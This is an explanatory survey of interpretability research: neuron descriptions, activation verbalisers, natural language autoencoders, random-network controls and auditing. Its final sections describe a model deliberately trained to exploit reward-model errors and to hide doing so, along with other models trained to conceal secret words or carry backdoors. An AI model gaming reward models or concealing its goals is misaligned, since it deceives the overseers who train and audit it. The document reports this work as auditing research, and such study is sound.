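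This means that a high score alone is no evidence for a description, though it doesn't prove that the language models used the clues. In the few fuzzing examples where the middle token pointed to the wrong answer, the models rarely gave that answer. Chen proposes to publish every score next to the best score a rule can get without using the description, and to repeat the test with descriptions shuffled among features. On passages cut at random places, which removes the position clue, one commercial model reached a correlation of 0.331 with the right descriptions and 0.013 with shuffled ones. An open model got 0.194 and 0.019. The descriptions therefore contain information about the features, but a correlation of 0.331 accounts for only about 11% of the variation in activation. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) uses a network with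 random weights as another control and reports that its features get scores similar to those of a trained network.

### The return to neurons in 2026

Several groups have since returned to studying neurons. In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues showed in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a model's behaviour can be explained with as few neurons as autoencoder entries. About 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model made verbs agree with their subjects. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) concludes that many features of transcoders, networks that learn a sparse replacement for a whole layer, are single neurons "in disguise". Learned features still score higher than neurons on the standard tests, though Chen's results make it harder to know how much weight to give those scores.

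Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, goes further and argues that researchers misread the early evidence against neurons. Almost no neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an image network from the 2010s, were easy to interpret. After Cammarata made ordinary improvements to the architecture, without changing the network's size or training data, 99–100% were. Unlike the ReLU neurons of the toy network, neurons in current language models can also take negative values, and positive and negative activations can have different functions. Each sign is one "pole" of the neuron. For the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

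Cammarata thinks many seemingly unrelated responses grew out of each other during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls the percentages preliminary and says they depend on how many weak activations one counts and what one regards as a single thing.

In November, Goodfire published more detailed experiments in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model contains many small subnetworks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. The team first set the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero each time the model ran. The loss rose by only 2.9%, so most of the model's predictions depend on a small share of strong activations.

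They then traced which earlier neurons drove each neuron and which later ones used its output, and grouped its activations accordingly. Most neurons had a single group or one that mattered far more than the others. AI agents described the neurons by running experiments on them instead of just reading a list of examples. Given a neuron's description, a judge model was 95% accurate at distinguishing passages in which the neuron fired from random text. The descriptions also made it possible to write texts that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

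In the most demanding test, the team switched a neuron off, which made the model's predictions worse, and then replaced its strong activations with values simulated from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could have repaired. The result is stronger evidence than a correlation because it depends on how the rest of the network uses the neuron's output, so a description that got the irrelevant activations right and the important ones wrong would fail the test.

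Two weeks later, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's fellowship programme, started from neurons' outputs. Whenever a neuron in a language model is active, it adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the activations that later layers receive. Shone and Dunlap used the J-lens to find which words that vector makes more likely. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once.

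One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" in texts about both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. Its automated description, based on the inputs that activate it, doesn't mention John. The neuron has two concepts, password crackers and Gospels, if you look at what activates it, but only one, "John", if you look at what it adds. This difference helps to explain why researchers disagree about how many neurons have several meanings. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), for instance, say in *NeuronScope* that neurons responding to several distinct concepts are widespread, and that methods that write a description in a single pass don't capture them well.

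In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap selected neurons by their descriptions and outputs and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

### Rare firings, other models and unusual text

An accuracy of 95% against random text can mean much less when someone uses the description to search ordinary text, where most neurons rarely fire. The following numbers are an illustration and not a result from Goodfire. Suppose a neuron fires on one passage in 1,000, and predictions from its description are right 95% of the time both when it fires and when it doesn't:

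```
passages                              100,000
neuron fires on                           100   of which predicted:          95
neuron doesn't fire on                 99,900   of which wrongly predicted:  4,995
share of predicted firings that are real = 95 / (95 + 4,995) ≈ 1.9%
```

About 98% of the predicted firings would be false alarms. For half of them to be real, the description could wrongly predict a firing on only about one in 1,000 of the passages where the feature doesn't fire. A test that mixes firing and random passages in similar numbers can't easily distinguish that error rate from one in 100. The difference matters to an assessor who wants to use the description to predict where a network will use a feature.

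*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) also questions the sparsity result, pointing out that it comes from one model and that Goodfire left unchanged a shared expert that processes every token. With the shared expert included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule instead of 7.8%. When all the neurons are ranked together, keeping 12% is enough to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%.

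inneratom-ai applied the same limit to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that a model needs for each token falls from 37.9% in the smallest to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needs per token rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Three other families show smaller rises. This doesn't contradict the finding that individual neurons are describable, but it means that explaining one prediction of a large model may require hundreds of thousands of descriptions, which only a program could read and combine.

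Routing may also make neurons look more selective than they are, since an expert's neurons receive only the tokens routed to that expert. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. They have not yet repeated this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

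The choice of texts is another weakness. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), the forum author testingthewaters asks which texts Goodfire used and lists kinds that deserve a separate test: gibberish, system prompts, made-up patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt, and jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The BERT neuron whose apparent meaning changed with the collection of texts is a good reason to take this concern seriously. Accurate descriptions also matter most to an assessor on unusual inputs, because ordinary tests already cover the common ones.

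### What remains undescribed

Most neurons in most models still have no description that anyone has checked. Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* (November 2026) announced a release with 8.6 million neurons from nine models and 1.3 million explanations from its community. Even if each explanation covered a different neuron, about 85% of the neurons would have none.

Even for closely studied neurons, descriptions cover weak activations poorly. Tigges and colleagues found that a neuron exerts most of its influence when its activation is in the top or bottom 3% of its range, and their descriptions work best there. Removing weak activations increases the loss only slightly, but the loss is averaged over a great deal of text. If a model behaved dangerously on one prompt in a million and weak activations contributed to that behavior, removing them would still hardly change the average loss.

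Neurons are also only part of a language model. Attention heads move information from one position in the text to another, and Oikarinen and colleagues exclude them from their framework because a head doesn't produce a single number to compare with a description.

Finally, a description of each neuron doesn't explain how the neurons work together. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong. These neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a reader could often guess what they were for.

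## Translating whole activations into text

If a single prediction of a large model depends on hundreds of thousands of neurons, nobody can read a separate description of each. An activation verbaliser is a language model that instead takes in the whole activation of another model, called the target, at one position in a text and writes a few sentences about it. The verbaliser usually starts as a copy of the target, because a copy already works with the same representations.

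### Copying an activation into another prompt

Early methods needed no training. In *Patchscopes*, Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024) run the target model on one prompt and copy the activation at a chosen layer and position. They then run the model on a second prompt, such as "Tell me facts about X", and overwrite the activation at X with the copy. The model then writes about whatever the copy encodes, and receives nothing else from the first prompt. When they copied activations for the last word of "Alexander the Great" from successive layers, the model wrote first about Great Britain, then the Great Depression, and finally Alexander.

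Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024), in *SelfIE*, had the same idea at about the same time. Their second prompt asks the model to repeat or summarise a message, and the activation takes the place of the message. They noticed that the model tends to keep writing after it has used up what the activation encodes. An activation for Mount Everest might produce "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction", of which only the name comes from the activation. They therefore score each word by how much the activation raised its probability:

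```
relevance of a word = P(word | earlier words, activation) − P(word | earlier words)
```

If "Everest" has a probability of 0.90 with the activation and 0.01 without it, its relevance is 0.89. If "attraction" has probabilities of 0.70 and 0.68, its relevance is only 0.02, because almost any model would predict it after "popular tourist". In a test on scenes from text-based games, the model had to choose between two possible states of an object. It was right 60–80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and did about as well as a linear probe trained on 100 examples.

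Neither method shows that the activation contained everything in the answer. If the activation encodes "France" and the second prompt asks for the capital, the later layers can supply "Paris" even if the activation doesn't encode it. Ghandeharioun and colleagues point this out, and claim only that the information can be decoded with the help of the remaining computation.

### Training a model to answer questions about activations

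A model that has never received an activation in place of a word often handles it badly, so researchers began to train verbalisers for the task. Training requires correct answers, but nobody has a list of what an activation encodes. In December 2024, Alexander Pan, Lijie Chen and Jacob Steinhardt addressed this with LatentQA by putting known information into the activations. Each training example consists of an activation, a question and an answer (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). A commercial language model writes the question, the answer and a control prompt, such as an instruction to talk like a pirate. The activation comes from the target model as it processes that prompt. The verbaliser receives only the activation and the question, perhaps "What is the assistant's tone?", and learns to produce the answer.

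Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained verbalisers on about a million examples of three kinds. They reused the LatentQA questions, turned seven labelled datasets into yes-or-no questions such as "Is this sentiment positive?", and had the verbaliser predict up to 20 tokens before or after the place the activation came from. The last task needs no labels, because the text itself contains the answer. Their oracles accept one activation or many. The software adds each activation v to the oracle's own activation h at a placeholder, after rescaling it to the same length:

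```
h′ = h + |h| · v / |v|
```

Training an oracle for Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, took only ten hours on one high-end graphics processor. Oracles trained on more varied data generally did better, even on tasks unlike any in training.

The oracles also guess, because they weren't trained to express uncertainty and usually produce an answer whether or not the activation supports one. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, trace part of the problem to the LatentQA data. Many of its questions ask about details of a prompt that an activation probably doesn't retain, which rewards guessing and vagueness. They replaced these with questions about what the target would write next in its reasoning, chosen so that the answer couldn't be inferred from the text so far. This raised the score on their benchmark, where 0 is chance,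 from 0.244 to 0.310, and other changes raised it to 0.435.

The researchers also tested a simple way to filter out guesses. For models trained to conceal a secret word, the oracle named the word correctly 46.6% of the time. When they asked ten times and kept only answers on which at least eight attempts agreed, 94.3% were correct, but only 19.4% of cases met that threshold.

### Natural language autoencoders

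Every method described so far either has no correct answers to check its text against or takes them from somewhere other than the activation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, published in May 2026 by Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic, introduces a method that uses the activation itself as the check. The method trains two models together. A verbaliser turns an activation into text, and a reconstructor tries to recover the activation from the text alone.

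| Method | Input besides the activation | Models that need training | Source of correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patchscopes, SelfIE | A prompt with a placeholder | None | None |
| LatentQA | A question | Verbaliser | Control prompts |
| Activation oracles | A question | Verbaliser | Control prompts, labelled datasets, neighbouring text |
| Natural language autoencoders | A fixed instruction | Verbaliser and reconstructor | The activation itself, after a start on model-written summaries |

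Both start as copies of the target, which itself stays unchanged. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that produced the activation, and a final linear step turns its last activation into the reconstruction. Training minimises the squared distance between the original activation h and the reconstruction ĥ:

```
h → verbaliser → text → reconstructor → ĥ

loss = average of |h − ĥ|²
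fraction of variance explained = 1 − loss / (average of |h − h̄|²)
```

Here h̄ is the average activation. The fraction of variance explained is 0 for a reconstructor that always returns h̄ and 1 for a perfect one. If the average squared distance between activations and h̄ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.15, the fraction is 0.7.

Untrained copies produce nonsense, so the team begins with supervised training. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text cut off at random points and lists the four or five features a language model would most need to predict what comes next. The verbaliser learns to produce this summary from the target's activation at the cut, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary. After this stage the pair explains 30–40% of the variance. The summaries are guesses, because Claude saw the text but not the activation, and the researchers acknowledge that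 this introduces unknown biases.

The verbaliser is then trained with reinforcement learning. It writes several texts for each activation, and the reconstructor converts each text back into an activation. Texts with smaller reconstruction errors get higher rewards, and training makes similar texts more likely. The reconstructor also learns from the same texts, by ordinary regression. The fraction of variance explained rises to 0.6–0.8, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each further gain of the same size takes many more steps than the one before.

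The loss does not require the text to be true, or even to be English. In some early runs without the supervised start, the text degenerated into gibberish while the reconstructions kept improving. The supervised start and a penalty for drifting from it keep the text readable. On five tests with known answers, the descriptions became more informative during training, though some gains were small. On one classification test, the score for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%.

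### From rabbit to mouse

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the target model uses what a description mentions by editing a description and feeding the change back into the model. They gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which it normally follows with a line ending in "rabbit". The description of its activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit, as if the model had chosen the rhyme before starting the line.

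The researchers changed every mention of the rabbit rhyme to fit a mouse: "rabbit" became "mouse", "habit" became "house" and "carrots" became "cheese". They ran the old and new descriptions through the reconstructor R and added the difference to the model's activation at the line break:

```
Δ = R(edited description) − R(original description)
h → h + α · |h| · Δ / |Δ|
```

The number α sets the strength of the edit. At 0.5 and above, the model no longer ended the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, about equally often. But the edit worked only about half the time, and some lines were garbled, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". A more exact version of the experiment, which replaced the whole activation with one reconstructed from the edited description, didn't change Opus 4.6's rhyme. It worked consistently on the older Claude Haiku 3.5,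 at a layer where earlier research had located the planning.

The edited description contained the word "mouse", so the edit may just have made the model more likely to write that word. Another experiment avoids this problem. Opus 4.6 had a hidden instruction saying that even numbers earn a reward, and when the user asked for an odd number, the model usually gave an even one. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and added the resulting difference, the model gave odd numbers more often than after a random change of the same kind. Neither edited word is a possible answer, so the edit must have affected something the model used to choose the number. But the behaviour was fragile, and the team could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

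Even a successful edit supports only the part of the description that changed. The rabbit description also quoted a line, "Wearing my white jacket, painting in the summer", that appears nowhere in the prompt. Anthropic's announcement of the method, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), uses this line as its example of an invented detail. The mouse edit left the line unchanged, so the test could not show whether it was accurate.

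### False claims and how to spot them

Such inventions are common. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another model extract checkable claims from the descriptions and compare them with the original text. The share of false claims was substantial and stayed about the same throughout training, even as the reconstructions improved. In *Natural Language Autoencoders*, Lin and Chanin (2026) repeat the warning to users of Neuronpedia, which offers the method for two open models, and ask researchers for tests that are hard to game.

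The verbaliser's claims about the theme of a text were true more often than its claims about names or quotations. For a text on Korean historical records, it got the subject right but named a source that the text doesn't mention. Most false claims were at least related to the text, which makes them harder for a reader to notice.

The team also ran the verbaliser on the last ten tokens of each text and found that claims from the final token were more likely to be true if they had also appeared at earlier positions. But neighbouring activations share much of their information and the same verbaliser reads them all, so these repetitions aren't independent confirmations, and a mistake about the theme could recur too.

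The reconstructor provides only a weak check on individual claims. On average, deleting a true claim from a description increased the reconstruction error more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to rely on for any single text.

All these checks test claims about the input, which anyone can verify by looking at it. Claims about the model's reasoning, such as that it suspects it is being tested, can't be checked this way because there is no original to compare them with. The researchers therefore read the descriptions for their themes and look for support from other methods.

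Additional training can reduce checkable errors. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) used a short final stage of training to reward a verbaliser for true claims about the text and penalise it for false ones. Its accuracy on such claims improved substantially. When they used the reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges. The reward does not cover claims about reasoning, because the judge cannot check them.

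The computation required limits how much an assessor can read. The verbaliser writes about 500 tokens per activation, so describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript takes about five million tokens of output. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider anything much longer impractical, and many transcripts from real use are longer. The reinforcement stage of training for the open model Gemma-3-27B took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. Bazzani and Mossing reduced the computation needed for reading by averaging the activations of neighbouring tokens before describing them. This worked well for information present throughout a passage, such as signs that the model was making something up, but it blurred information found mainly at one token.

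### Why a good reconstruction can contain false sentences

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that reconstruction tests whether a text is sufficient to identify an activation, and that a text can do this without describing the activation truthfully. Similarly, a library's shelf mark identifies a book without describing its contents. Chalnev's independent version of the method illustrates the difference. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), its descriptions were good enough to pick the right activation out of 1,000 in 95.7% of cases, yet simple linear probes classified the same activations better.

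Training can leave false claims in a verbaliser's descriptions. Suppose a verbaliser describes the stop-sign network's hidden activation (0.9, 0.2) as "a red octagon against a dark sky, in France", although the photograph is from Canada. If the reconstructor ignores the country, it can still return exactly (0.9, 0.2), so training doesn't penalise the mistake. The verbaliser and reconstructor could also develop a code in which "in France" means that h2 is low and "in Spain" means that it is high. The reconstructor would then use the country to recover h2, so deleting the false claim would make the reconstruction worse.

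In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) found both problems. The first appeared in a public autoencoder for the open model Qwen-2.5-7B. Its reconstructions scored 0.84 on a scale based on the angle between activations, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Dingeto replaced 1,517 specific claims in its descriptions, one at a time, with false alternatives. The reconstruction became noticeably worse for only about 2% of them. This is a lower bound because the test isn't sensitive. A related check recovered a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. The score held up when Dingeto paraphrased the descriptions but collapsed when the content words were masked, so it mostly reflects the general subject. Probes could not recover many specific facts from these activations either, which suggests that the verbaliser added details the activation didn't contain.

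Codes appeared in small models trained on artificial stories and market scenes, where Dingeto knew exactly what each activation encoded. They developed in all five runs of the standard training. To detect them, Dingeto replaced the reconstructor with one trained separately. The reconstruction then depended on 8–23% of coded claims, down from 53–89%, but it depended on true claims as much as before.

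Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes in their autoencoders by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their paragraphs and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, which is good evidence against codes that depend on wording or order. But these tests would miss a code made of false statements in plain language, because a false statement such as "in France" keeps its meaning when translated. Nobody has shown that large autoencoders use such codes, and a separately trained reconstructor would be a better way to look for them.

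Dingeto's remedy changes the target instead of the verbaliser. While the target trains, small linear classifiers predict chosen content from one of its activations, and their errors count towards the target's loss, so the target learns to keep that content readable. In Pythia-160M, a small language model, this barely reduced prediction quality. A newly trained probe could then rank true claims above false ones with an AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.82 without the extra training. The verbaliser improved less, with 44–46% of the words it attributed to the text actually there, up from about 6%.

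This gives an assessor something better than prose to check, but only for content that the developers chose in advance. They can't add the property to a model whose weights are fixed, and it fades within a few hundred steps of further training without the classifiers. The property also covers only what an activation stores, and when Dingeto altered the stored content, the model's behaviour barely changed.

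### Whether the text reveals anything about the target

A true description can still be useless to an assessor who already has the input. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, use "privileged" for information that is accessible from a model's internal state but not from its inputs and outputs. They tested whether verbalisers provide any, and began with the questions that earlier studies had used, such as which currency a country has or which sport an athlete plays. They compared verbalisers with the same language model when it simply read the question and the original text:

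| Share of correct answers | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Verbaliser trained on LatentQA | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Same model, original text, no activations | 0.64 | 0.68 |

Since the model did as well without any activations, a high score on these questions is no evidence of privileged information. The team then trained a model to recover the input text from activations, and had an ordinary copy of Llama answer from the recovered text. This approach matched the LatentQA verbaliser on average. A verbaliser could therefore also be recovering what the target had read and answering from its own knowledge.

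Li and colleagues separated the two models' knowledge by inventing people with favourite foods, sports and other attributes, then training the target, but not the verbaliser, on their biographies. When the attributes fitted the stereotypes suggested by people's names, the LatentQA verbaliser named the right country 72% of the time. This fell to 3% when the researchers shuffled the attributes among the people, and to zero when the names and attributes were entirely made up. They also tried the reverse, with a verbaliser trained on the made-up facts and a target that was not. A faithful verbaliser should not have reported any of these facts, but this one gave them 12–45% of the time, depending on the attribute.

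Karvonen and colleagues later answered part of the objection by rebuilding the shuffled test and giving the target only a person's name. They had trained their oracle on activations from the original model, before that model learned the biographies. The oracle answered about 14% of questions correctly for open models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5, while an untrained copy of the open models answered about 5% correctly. The prompt and the oracle's own knowledge can't explain the improvement, so some of it must come from the target's activations. The oracle still failed to recover most of the open models' knowledge, since they answered over 80% of such questions correctly when asked directly.

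Subtraction is another way to remove the input's contribution. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted the original model's activations from those of models trained to conceal a secret word. Descriptions of the difference revealed the word for most of the models. Both the original and the trained model can be given the same text, so the text can't be the source of the word.

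Bazzani and Mossing tested whether descriptions of a model's activations reveal information that it encodes but can't report well. They asked Qwen3-8B for the age group of a blog's author, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer. For almost all of 32 ways of asking, the model was more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the document. This is hard to explain if descriptions only repeat the input. But the information wasn't privileged in the strict sense, because the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the documents alone. Bazzani and Mossing also cite a study in which several methods based on activations, including these autoencoders, were no better than a reader of the transcript at predicting whether editing a prompt would change a model's behaviour. This is a serious limitation for an assessor, because much of the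 job is predicting behaviour on other inputs.

Li and colleagues found that a LatentQA verbaliser based on Ministral mostly failed on Llama's activations. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) solves much of this problem with a small adapter for each target model, which converts its activations into a form that one shared model can read. On a measure of similarity to the correct answer, this version scored 0.344 for activations from a small Qwen model, against 0.327 for LatentQA and 0.234 for an activation oracle. But the adapter first learns to reconstruct the input text, and the later training questions are about that text. The paper therefore calls the method a readout of a representation, not a causal explanation. An assessor who uses any of these tools should also put the same questions to a model that is given only the transcript, and give extra weight only to what the verbaliser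 adds.

### Information that may not come out in words

A description that omits something is no evidence that the activation lacks it. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes a concept's presence in an activation from an oracle's ability to put it into words. Dingeto's experiments measured this gap. In the artificial market scenes, probes recovered some facts from the activations 55–72% of the time, but the verbaliser stated them correctly only 15–26% of the time. In Pythia-160M after the extra training, when a probe and the verbaliser found equally many of the text's words, the probe was right about 80% of the time and the verbaliser 44–63%. Larger reconstructors and direct rewards for true statements didn't close the gap.

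The training objective explains some omissions. An autoencoder that explains 80% of the variance leaves out a fifth of it, and it selects details by how much they help the reconstruction, not by how much they matter to an assessor. As with the weak activations of neurons, a description could omit something that determines whether a model behaves safely, and the score would hardly change. Bazzani and Mossing saw useful information disappear this way. Descriptions of a model solving mathematics problems mentioned plausible solution methods more often early in training and less often later, although the reconstructions kept improving.

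The information may also be at a different layer from the one the verbaliser reads. Their standard verbaliser read layer 24 of Qwen3-8B. When they planted a concept at layer 12, the verbaliser named it more reliably from an activation at layer 12 or 18 than from one at layer 24, where it had been trained. A version that read 28 layers at once was more sensitive to planted concepts.

Some information in activations might be impossible to put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. The model may be unable to state the trigger even though other methods can detect it in the activations, and a verbaliser that starts as a copy of the model could have the same limitation. They call this concern speculative and had not found it to be an obstacle in their own work. However, a verbaliser might read information that linear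 probes miss, such as the day of the week in models that arrange the days in a circle, although its description of one activation would not reveal the circle.

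## Auditing a model through its internal representations

Every auditing tool, from saliency maps to activation verbalisers, sometimes produces a convincing but wrong account, so a careful auditor tests what the tool reports. The auditor starts with a hypothesis, for example that the stop-sign network misses signs against bright skies, and uses a tool to look for the cause in the activations. As a control, the auditor repeats the analysis on something that can't have the suspected property, to see whether the tool reports it anyway. The auditor then checks the finding with a method that doesn't share the tool's weaknesses, such as darkening the sky and running the network again. The final report states what the auditor examined as well as what they found.

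### A dead salmon and networks with random weights

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain whose signals appeared to predict the emotional content of the photographs. The researchers had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. At the usual 5% threshold, 1,000 tests on pure noise produce about 50 false positives.

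*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar cases for neural networks. Researchers have obtained plausible findings from networks with random weights using saliency maps, probes, sparse autoencoders and methods that search for circuits, the parts of a network that carry out a particular task. The paper also runs 300 sentences from film reviews through a BERT model with random weights. A probe trained on the activations predicted better than chance whether a review was positive. Random layers scramble their input but rarely erase it, so the activations still depend on whether a sentence contained "wonderful" or "dreadful", and the probe learns from labelled examples which differences go with praise.

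The proposed remedy is to compare a finding with what random networks produce, and not just with guessing. The auditor randomises the network's weights B times, runs the whole analysis on each copy and calculates a p-value:

```
p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well as the real network) / (B + 1)
```

If 30 of 100 random copies did at least as well as the trained model, p would be 0.31, and the finding would not be evidence that training had produced anything. With 20 copies, the smallest possible p is 0.048, just under the usual threshold of 0.05, so the test doesn't have to take much compute.

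Ordinary, trained BERT failed this test for sentiment. Probes on every layer had beaten guessing by a wide margin, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 random copies of the model. For parts of speech, only the middle layers passed. The other layers may still contain grammatical information, but much of it is already in the vectors for individual words and remains after a pass through random layers.

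Which parts of a model to randomise depends on the question. For Pythia-160M, the researchers kept the word vectors and randomised only the layers above them. They trained probes to predict a place's latitude and longitude from its name. Probes on the word vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation, and probes on the output of the random layers explained about 38%. Probes on the trained model's final layers did clearly better than 38%, so training those layers had contributed something.

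Switching off a neuron doesn't always reveal whether a network uses it. Suppose a network copies its input X, which is 0 or 1, into two neurons, A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. An auditor who switches off A sees no change and may conclude that A is irrelevant, but switching off B alone has no effect either. These results fit both "the network uses A" and "the network uses B", and neither explanation is simpler because the neurons are interchangeable. Forcing A to 1 while X is 0 changes the output to 1, which rules out the explanation that only B matters. In a large network, however, nobody knows in advance where the duplicate pathways are, so an edit that changes nothing is weak evidence that a feature plays no part in a behaviour.

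### Sparse autoencoders under the same test

For sparse autoencoders, the paper relies on *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, which trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised copies of them. It then scored a language model's descriptions of 100 features from each autoencoder. For the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised networks overlapped.

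Another control, in which the researchers replaced each token's vector with fresh noise every time it occurred, helps to explain this, because the scores fell to near chance. Ordinary text is therefore enough to produce features that people can describe, provided that each token has a consistent vector. Features in the later layers of the trained models did respond to a wider range of tokens, while those from random networks mostly remained tied to one or a few. A description such as "the word 'bank'" can be accurate and still reflect only the input. An auditor has better evidence of learning if the feature also responds to other words with related meanings.

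In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised the autoencoder instead of the network, keeping some of its parts fixed at random values, or close to them, throughout training. These partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 for how well descriptions fitted their features, against 0.90 for fully trained ones, and were just as good for making targeted changes to a model's output (0.73 against 0.72).

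The same team made artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much rarer than others, and tested four autoencoder designs on them. Three designs recovered only 7–9% of the features and the fourth recovered 43%, although all four explained about 71% of the variance. Almost all the recovered features were among the most frequent. This is a serious weakness in an auditing tool, because the behaviour an auditor is looking for may be rare.

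### Blind trials with a planted flaw

A control shows whether a tool produces false positives. To test whether auditors can find a real flaw, researchers can plant one in a model and give the model to people who don't know what the flaw is. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues did this in 2025 with a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 (*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*).

The flaw concerned reward models, programs that imitate human ratings and help developers train chatbots. The researchers first trained Haiku on invented documents about an Oxford study that had supposedly found 52 errors shared by all reward models. According to these documents, reward models prefer recipes with chocolate, for example, and mark down answers that recommend seeing a doctor. Further training then taught the model to exploit 47 of the errors and to hide that it was doing so. It also exploited the other five,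 as well as new ones described in news articles in a prompt. The researchers concluded that it had learned a general goal of doing whatever reward models rate highly.

Four teams investigated the model. To succeed, they had to name this cause and identify more than 90% of the 52 behaviours.

| Team | Access | Researcher-hours until the main discovery | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model weights, training data, sparse autoencoders | 1.5 | Found |
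| 2 | Model weights, training data, sparse autoencoders | 31 | Found |
| 3 | Model weights and training data, no autoencoders | 10 | Found |
| 4 | Conversation with the model only | More than 70 | Not found |

Team 1's only active member gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors" and looked at which autoencoder features responded. One feature was about errors in reward models, and its examples led the member to the invented documents. Team 3 wrote the opening of a secret note, ending in "I should remember not to mention", and had the model continue it hundreds of times. The continuations repeatedly mentioned reward models and an Oxford study. The team was about to search the data for these terms when it found the documents by searching for an invented person's name that happened to recur in them.

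The teams' times are weak evidence of the value of autoencoders. Teams 1 and 2 began as one team, which the organisers split after a single researcher solved the task in 90 minutes, before most of the others were awake. The organisers therefore defined the fastest team by its success. Marks and colleagues also found afterwards that a simple search by meaning could have replaced autoencoders in the winning approach, though autoencoders did better on some other queries.

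The trial is better evidence for the value of training data. Every successful team found the invented documents, which made up 0.01% of a collection of 4.5 million texts. Team 3 never looked inside the model in practice, so its main advantage over team 4 was access to the data. Team 4 identified fewer than 15% of the behaviours and could not rule out that the developers had trained the model to show each one directly. But the training data may not contain documents that describe a real fault.

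### Automated auditors

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the trial in 2026 with an AI agent as the auditor. They used Claude Sonnet 4.6 because it had no knowledge of the original game, and gave it different combinations of tools. They had trained the natural language autoencoder and the sparse autoencoder on general text that didn't include the invented documents.

According to Anthropic, auditors without access to training data found the root cause in 12–15% of attempts when they had the natural language autoencoder and in less than 3% when they didn't, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the auditor got the model to put chocolate in a recipe and read descriptions of its activations, some of which identified this as a known bias of reward models. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help in any condition. They had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none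 for the idea connecting it to the other behaviours.

Auditors sometimes did worse with more data. With only the first-stage training texts, they often searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost immediately, and the natural language autoencoder added nothing. Fewer succeeded when they also had data from later training. They mostly looked in that later data, apparently because they assumed misbehaviour starts in the later stages.

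The 12–15% figure warrants caution. The verbaliser started as a copy of the flawed model, so it had indirectly learned about the Oxford study and could have mentioned it without using the activation. Running it on activations from an ordinary copy of Haiku would show how often that happens. The result also depended on the layer, since a verbaliser for a later layer named individual behaviours but not their common cause. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports with instructions that the researchers had changed to give more credit for evidence from inside the model.

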